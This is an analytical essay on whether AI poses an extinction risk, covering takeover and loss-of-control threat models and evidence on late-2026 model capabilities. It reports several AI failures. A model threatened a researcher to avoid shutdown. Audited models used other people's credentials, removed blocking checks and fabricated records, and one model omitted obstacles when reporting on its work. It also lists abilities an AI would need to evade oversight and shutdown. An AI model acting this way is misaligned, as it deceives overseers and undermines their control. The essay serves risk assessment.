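# Does AI pose an extinction risk today, and how much should short-term shifts in opinion count?

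## What does it mean to say that AI poses an extinction risk today?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that every human being dies because of what AI systems do or what people do with them. Researchers who worry about it usually describe two routes. People could use very capable AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or AI systems could escape human control and pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The worry is much older than today's chatbots. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers warned that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it.

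The claim entered wide public debate on May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of people, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers' aim, stated in their preamble, was to "open up discussion". An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the topic into the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers worth hearing.

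The sentence gave no date or probability, which probably made it easier to sign. The press release was more specific about the source of the danger, which it attributed to "advanced, future AI systems". When researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued similar warnings in September 2026, they included dates and, in one case, a percentage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. Many of those people had no way of knowing which outcome or which AI systems the odds referred to.

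This question is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A developer turns a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. When companies release a new frontier model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Brookings cites a 2025 example in which Anthropic disclosed that a model under test sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down.

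### Extinction and the outcomes near it

Extinction means that no humans survive. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It includes permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer decide what happens to them. Forecasters also ask about mass death short of extinction, often using a threshold of at least 10% of the world's population dying within five years. A disaster that killed 10%, or about 800 million people, would be unprecedented but would leave more than seven billion alive.

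The estimated risk depends heavily on which of these outcomes we ask about. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI causes the 10% catastrophe and a 3% chance that it causes extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2% and 0.4%, so both medians were four to five times lower for extinction.

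Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), has given several figures of this kind. According to the same explainer, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%. He gave roughly even odds that humanity irreversibly spoils its own future, which need not kill anyone. The figure in the headline of Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, is for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. None of these is a probability of extinction, since even the death of "most humans" can leave billions of survivors. Christiano again spoke of most people dying when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence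 without better alignment, after which "most people could die", as Axios quoted him.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much of the risk of AI takeover is extinction risk. He guesses that about 25% of takeovers would lead to literal extinction, which he defines as the death of every human within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. In the other 75%, he expects around 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll across all takeovers is roughly half of humanity. Someone who accepts these guesses and puts the chance of takeover at 20% should therefore put the chance of extinction by that route at 5%.

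Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that such AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. A reader who commented on his notes put the probability of such a preference at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction after a takeover far more likely. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also thinks the likelihood of extinction after a takeover should change few people's plans, because a takeover is terrible whether that likelihood is 10% or 90%. That is a fair point about what to do, but it doesn't justify reporting a takeover probability as the probability that everyone dies.

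Public discussion often combines extinction and other catastrophic outcomes under the label p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The press reports Hinton's often-repeated 10–20% as a chance of extinction, alongside Amodei's 25%, which was his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly". Scholars also combine these outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into schools, including an "extinction doctrine" that covers everyone who expects either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

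"Loss of control" also has more than one definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even this need not lead to extinction, since outcomes range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that definition, a company could lose control briefly and regain it by switching the system off. They also cite a finer scale, which runs from "deviation" (little harm, easy to stop) through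 "bounded" loss of control (severe harm that people can still interrupt) to "strict" loss of control (severe and hard to interrupt). A newspaper report of an AI "out of control" may refer to any point on that scale.

### What "today" can mean

Taken literally, the claim is that an AI system that exists today could kill everyone. Few of the people who warn of extinction believe this, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current capabilities are still insufficient even for a loss of control.

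The September warnings mostly concerned machines that companies are building or will build within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems, as saying that "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen "in the next few years". The journalists added that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. They reported that the researchers were alarmed by the prospect of AI that soon improves itself, with each version harder to predict and control than the one before. On this reading, "today" means that companies are already on the way to building the dangerous system, although it does not exist yet.

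A person can also mean that decisions made now raise the risk from later systems, however far off those are. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", which is a charge about their present conduct. Axios offered a comparison in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Even if their own plane were safe, the passengers would have good reason to ask why Boeing was building the next one. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the risk. That objection is strongest against this meaning of the claim, because criticism of present decisions is incomplete until someone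 names a better one.

The urgency of present decisions depends heavily on timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A Brookings essay argued in July 2025 for waiting, or at least for putting more urgent harms first, because superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field) seemed remote. The essay found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Fourteen months later, Axios described large advances in that ability over the previous year, so this part of the argument is now much weaker. But the essay also called it extremely risky to develop superintelligence before solving alignment, so its disagreement with the Anthropic researchers was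 largely about how much time remains.

The extinction risk from today's AI can be low even if the risk over the next decade is much higher. MyJoyOnline reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from existing models "low". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his view that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. The first estimate concerns existing models, and the second concerns future ones. A doctor can likewise tell a patient that nothing is wrong now but that the risk of a heart attack over ten years is one in ten.

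A reassuring test of present systems also does not refute the longer forecast. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They add that it places no limit on how plausible loss of control becomes as systems grow more capable.

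### Forecast windows and the hazard rate

A probability of extinction means little without a forecast window, the period it covers. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, Marks of the next few years and Hubinger of the next ten. The window for Christiano's 20% starts only when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so converting it into a risk for any calendar year would first require a forecast of when that happens.

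Even over a clearly defined period, the risk could be spread evenly or concentrated in certain years. Statisticians describe this with a hazard rate, which is the risk per unit of time given that the catastrophe has not yet happened. Suppose the risk of extinction over ten years is 10%, so the chance of survival is 90%. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, which gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. This is slightly above 1% because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the previous years.

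Now suppose the hazard doubles every year, as it might if systems kept growing more capable and safeguards did not keep up. The tenth year is then 512 times as dangerous as the first. For the ten-year total to stay at 10%, the first year's risk must be about 0.01%.

| Year | Constant hazard | Hazard that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 1.05% | 1.3% |
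| 10 | 1.05% | about 5% |
| All ten years | 10% | 10% |

Two people can thus agree on a 10% risk within a decade and differ a hundredfold on the risk in the coming year. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the person who assumes the yearly risk is constant should put the risk for the remaining five at about 5%, while the person who assumes it doubles every year should still say 9.7%, because almost all of the danger lay in the second half of the decade.

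Both curves are illustrations. The real hazard could, for example, rise while AI systems advance faster than the methods for controlling them, then fall once those methods improve. Still, Hubinger's two remarks fit a rising hazard better than a flat one, because a constant 1.05% a year would mean about a one in 95 chance that everyone dies in the next twelve months, which few people would call low.

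## What would an AI system have to be able to do to cause human extinction?

Whether a low risk this year could become a high one within a decade depends on what an AI system would need to kill everyone, which would be extremely difficult. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American think tank RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring eight billion people below 4,000, a catastrophe would have to leave fewer than one in two million alive.

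People also live in almost every environment on Earth, and they react to danger. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and unfold faster than humanity could understand the threat and respond. Much of the damage that software could do most directly would fall short of this. A long failure of power grids and payment systems might kill enormous numbers of people in cities, but would do much less harm to subsistence farmers who barely use either.

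*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets out what a complete argument for extinction would have to contain. It is a conceptual preprint with no experiments or probability estimates, so it is useful for finding gaps in an argument. Even with evidence that AI could disrupt the world economy, further evidence is needed that the disruption would cause civilisation to collapse, and that the collapse would lead to extinction. Each step needs its own explanation of why people could not stop the process, adapt to it or outlive it.

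### RAND's search for a scenario that kills everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. A single convincing scenario would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would ever try, and they did not count societal collapse as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and the deliberate heating of the planet.

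Nuclear war looked the least likely of these to kill everyone. The team considered three ways AI might lead to it: a government could build AI into its chain of decisions, an AI could deceive the people with authority to order a launch, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But Vermeer writes that even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would probably survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that its authors "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

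The team took disease more seriously. Vermeer calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat" because he thinks someone could probably design a pathogen with close to 100% lethality and an AI could spread it rapidly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach and kill them after the society that ran its power stations and data centres had collapsed. The report is more guarded than Vermeer's article. The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

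The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more potent greenhouse gases in bulk, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI might help to bring it about. Vermeer's article suggests that an AI could organise the production while evading international monitoring. He compares the quantity needed with the world's annual plastic production, so the AI would have to hide a very large industrial operation.

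The team drew four requirements from these cases. The AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its actions, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, although he thinks someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

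AI has a clear role in the disease scenario, though some people might survive it. The heating scenario would kill everyone but has no clear role for AI. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve but that it is "not absurd" to think it could happen. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more research on AI safety.

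This is useful evidence that three known methods are difficult, but much weaker evidence that no other method exists, since three researchers can only examine the dangers they think of.

### If the AI takes control first

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which objected that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, whereas those who seize power seldom need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. Once an AI, or a group led by one, had gained control in a similar way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

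Taking control first would make the later steps easier. In RAND's pandemic scenario, isolated communities are hard to reach because society is breaking down at the same time. An AI that already ran the world's industry could build robots and power supplies before it harmed anyone. It might also cause extinction without aiming to, as a side effect of what it did with land, energy or the atmosphere. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a system can be dangerous without being hostile, because it may choose actions that harm people if its criterion for choosing leaves out their interests.

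Mathematical results also give some reason to expect AI systems to attempt to gain control. In certain models of decision-making, the best policy for many different goals keeps options open or increases control over future outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that these results describe ideal policies in simplified worlds. They do not show that a trained AI system will seek power, or that it would succeed.

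One reader of the Observatory's reply accused it of changing the question, because RAND had asked which methods could kill everyone and losing control does not make nuclear weapons any better at that. Others wanted a concrete example. The Observatory answered that anyone who controls a population can turn part of it against the rest, as many historical genocides show. It also acknowledged that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

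Another weakness of the Rotterdam comparison is that the Dutch surrendered to an army with soldiers and administrators ready to occupy the country. An AI would first have to recruit people or build machines to do this. Most Dutch people also survived the occupation, so the example supports the claim that taking control can require little force, but it doesn't show that extinction follows. Greenblatt's guess, described earlier, was that extinction would follow about a quarter of AI takeovers.

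### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower way to lose control, in which people gradually lose influence over society's main systems as AI takes on more of the work and the decisions, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that this could lead to an existential catastrophe without a single transformative advance in AI or an overtly hostile system, because present trends and incentives already point that way.

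People might not recognise disempowerment while it was happening. Sienicki and Sienicki note that each decision to delegate can be reasonable by itself, because the AI system is faster or more reliable, and that people can keep formal authority long after they have lost real influence. Suppose a hospital keeps the legal right to switch off the system that schedules its operations but no longer employs anyone who could do the scheduling. Its managers could not use that right without halting operations. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence that people can reverse, even with difficulty, does not qualify.

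This route would not necessarily lead to extinction, since people could remain numerous, healthy and even rich. Extinction would require a further step. For example, institutions that no longer relied on human workers or voters might stop providing what people need to live.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence declines. In one of the two accounts it examines, AI erodes economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. The assumption is hard to maintain in that account, because a collapse severe enough to threaten the species would probably also stop the factories and power stations on which AI depends. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.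 AI can keep advancing under those conditions, but humans can also survive. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a more direct argument for existential catastrophe than for extinction.

### How the routes combine

RAND examined its three methods mainly one at a time, but its report accepts that a capable adversary might combine them. A combination might cause extinction even if no single method could. For example, a disease would not have to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. A society that had already collapsed would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out long after the original attack.

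Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways in which failures can combine. First, several services can share a weakness. If banks, ports and hospitals all rely on the same AI model, one flaw may stop them together. Second, damage can spread from one service to another. A communications failure can delay repairs to the power grid, and the lack of power then keeps communications down. This kind of loop is especially dangerous because it also weakens the response. A country may still have engineers and spare parts but no way to get them where they are needed.

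Backups can break such a loop if they do not depend on whatever has failed. In mathematical models of linked networks, failures can cascade from one network to the next and back, but the two authors warn that this does not establish a path to extinction. To cause extinction, the damage would still have to reach people who depend little on any of the networks.

They also separate the probability of a disaster from the probability that humanity never recovers. Let *C* be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *E* be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

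P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The first term covers disasters from which humanity does not recover, and the second covers permanent losses without such a disaster, as in gradual disempowerment. The paper gives no numbers for either. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, one catastrophe in twenty is permanent, and the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe is 2%, then the total risk is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%, most of it from futures in which everyone might still be alive.

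### Would intelligence be enough?

People who think extinction is very likely often expect a superintelligence to take over with technology that does not exist yet; Vermeer gives nanotechnology as an example. If they are right, we learn little from listing today's physical obstacles, because a much cleverer system would find ways around them. The Observatory criticises RAND on these grounds, arguing that its researchers were trying to predict the choices of something vastly smarter than themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that intelligence is not enough, because what a system can do also depends on the tools and resources it can use, the authority people give it, and its ability to coordinate with others. A model that can operate machinery poses different risks from the same model when it only answers questions.

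A common objection is that an AI has no body and would struggle to get the materials, energy, factories and manual labor it needed. According to RAND's report, the disease scenario would require generally capable robots or human assistance. The usual reply is that people can do the physical work. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire them, and even a system that only produces text can affect the world when people act on what it writes. This reply works well for the early stages of a plan but badly for the last, because there is nobody left to hire when almost everyone is dead. By then the AI would need robots that could do the remaining work and an industry that could maintain them.

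Another objection is that even a very intelligent system cannot work out every fact about biology or engineering by reasoning alone and would have to test some things. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that good performance on an information task does not establish success in a laboratory. In addition, no one can rehearse a plan for extinction at full scale. A defender of the high-risk view can reply that simulation reduces the number of tests, that human laboratories could carry out the rest, and that the system could wait for the results. But experiments take time and leave traces, and waiting gives people more chances to notice. The need for experiments therefore makes a secret, sudden attack much less plausible, but it does little to protect people from an AI that already has control and no deadline.

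The third obstacle is human resistance, because people would try to switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki consider shutdown an effective safeguard in many settings, but it works only if people recognise the danger in time, can find the components responsible, and can stop them without causing greater harm. This would be harder if the system had copies in several countries, or if a hospital or power grid could not run without it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they might not resist at all.

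That would take extraordinary persuasion, since it would have to work on rival governments and on people who rarely use digital media. History also gives the optimists some support, because aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed better safety rules and institutions over time. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as evidence that institutions can adapt, but note that it does not show they will adapt soon enough. Aviation could learn from its crashes because people were still alive to investigate them, which would not be true after an extinction.

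### The abilities to look for

Intelligence could help a system acquire the abilities it needs, but it cannot replace them. RAND's four requirements are a good basis for a list of these abilities, with some changes to cover the other routes. The objective of causing extinction does not belong on the list, because it concerns what a system is inclined to do. That objective could also come from a human attacker, or extinction could be a side effect of something else.

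Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating any set of conditions as necessary for every route. If a person planned an attack and carried out the physical work, for example, the AI would need less autonomy. The following list therefore applies to an AI that acts largely by itself and against human opposition. If it took control first, it could develop the last two abilities afterwards. Each ability has to work reliably in the real world, and the system needs them in combination. To cause human extinction, such an AI would have to be able to:

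1. Carry out a plan over months or years without human direction, and revise it when a step fails or people respond.
2. Hide its purpose and its actions from developers, security services and other AI systems until people can no longer stop it.
3. Persuade, pay or deceive people into helping for as long as it needs human labour.
4. Gain control of physical systems that could kill on a vast scale, such as weapons, laboratories or heavy industry. Access to a computer network counts only if it leads to that control.
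5. Solve the scientific and engineering problems that stand between having those systems and using them to cause extinction, including problems that require experiments.
6. Keep operating while governments and companies try to find its copies, cut off their power and remove their access.
7. Reach survivors everywhere, including communities that have isolated themselves and depend little on modern infrastructure.
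8. Supply its own electricity, repairs and replacement hardware after the people who used to provide them have died.

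## Do the AI systems of late 2026 have those abilities?

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), which drew on the broadest group of experts, more than 100 people, judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were getting better at relevant things such as working without supervision. AI agents could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They still failed at some much simpler things, such as counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

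The February judgment is ten months old, which is a long time in this field. The same team had published an interim update in October 2025, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that its members thought AI was advancing too fast for one report a year. The next large assessment was a preliminary report released in July 2026 by a United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. That is compatible with the February judgment, because a lack of guarantees about future systems is little evidence of what present ones can do. Judging the systems of late 2026 requires looking at particular tests, which are far better for some of the eight abilities than for others.

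### Long plans, secrecy and human helpers

An AI acting alone would need to carry out a plan over months or years. To measure progress towards this, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives models the same tasks. It then estimates each model's 50% task horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need tasks long enough for a model to fail regularly, and if they have very few, they can't tell a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

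Sixteen hours is two working days. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven more times to reach a year of work. Even then, the model would fail at half of the tasks that long. If a model had to complete ten two-day tasks in a row, with a 50% chance of success on each and no second try, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty, since an agent can often notice a failure and try again, but it shows why recovering from errors matters so much in a long plan.

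The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests frontier models before their release, reported in December 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time. Two years earlier the figure was below 5%, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

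The longest recent example comes from the developer Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes how Fable coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to produce a working prototype of an operating system. This is impressive, but nobody was trying to stop the agents. It is also a single success that Anthropic chose to publicise, and a success rate would be more informative.

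Secrecy is harder to measure, because auditors can count only the deceptions they catch. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026 and quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These deceptions are real but small, and each took place within a single job. To hide a lethal project from governments for months, an AI would have to keep its stories consistent across many people and systems, and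 no published test comes close to measuring that ability.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, though it also covers only short periods. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at influencing people. Persuading someone once is much easier than keeping a group of helpers working on a secret attack and stopping them from going to the police.

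### Breaking into computers, and what lies beyond them

AI systems have advanced fastest at computer attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must get from an initial foothold to a final target. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and concluded that the model could exploit systems with "weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

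On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model began with access to the network but no login credentials. To succeed, it had to recover the stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the research section.

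GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September, succeeded in 11 of 12, and a fault in the test equipment cut the other run short, according to enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are hours of machine time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test these and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range.

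The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No human or AI team was watching for intruders, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, as the designers had intended them to do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, but he still called the result a significant step up.

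OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra turned known flaws into working attacks in 100% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced of these abilities to a group of testers at first.

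An outside assessment found a limit. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate is 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". (Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a category that looks harder to people may not be harder for a model.)

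A break-in is also only a first step towards controlling physical systems. An administrator's password gives access to files, accounts and other computers. The model would still have to reach the machinery, understand it, and operate it despite resistance from people on site, who can often disconnect it or run it by hand. Zero Energy ended before any of those steps. It is good evidence that recent models can take over an unguarded office network, but weak evidence that they could seize weapons or heavy industry.

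### Biology and other science

RAND's disease scenario would require laboratory work. The most direct evidence on whether AI makes such work easier is a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only ordinary internet resources. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

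The trial found no uplift, meaning that AI help did not raise people's success rate above what they could manage with other available tools. But only nine people finished, so it could easily have missed a doubling of that rate. The models were also more than a year behind those of late 2026. AISI's December 2025 report was more worrying, since it found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Both findings can be right if AI helps people with single procedures but seldom gets a beginner through a whole sequence of them.

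At the lower of Anthropic's two danger levels, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November.

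thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results behind the November decision. Anthropic had 16 people work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one involving rare earths. In the first group 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in the second 14 said so. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

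The graders also scored how feasible the proposals were, and no report so far has received more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. It could help experts produce a plan about seven times as fast, but the plan would probably not work. Someone skilled enough to spot the errors could still benefit, so an expert with AI help is a more serious concern than a novice with the same model or a model working alone.

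OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical". thezvi, who reads many system cards closely, doubted that the model should be rated "Critical" but was not confident.

AI's abilities in basic science have also grown. Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A physicist can check a calculation about black holes on paper, but a new pathogen would require experiments. According to Inside Privacy's summary of Bengio and colleagues, there is substantial uncertainty about how much AI's biological abilities raise the real-world risk, because there are practical barriers to producing biological weapons.

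### Surviving without people

A system that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to shut down. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark that splits self-replication into skills: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 categories when it had ten tries at each task. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept working. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

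This result is now old, and the later cyber tests suggest that current models would do much better at breaking into systems and moving between them. Those tests don't measure whether a copy could survive while companies and governments searched for it. A copy of a frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, which its owner can turn off.

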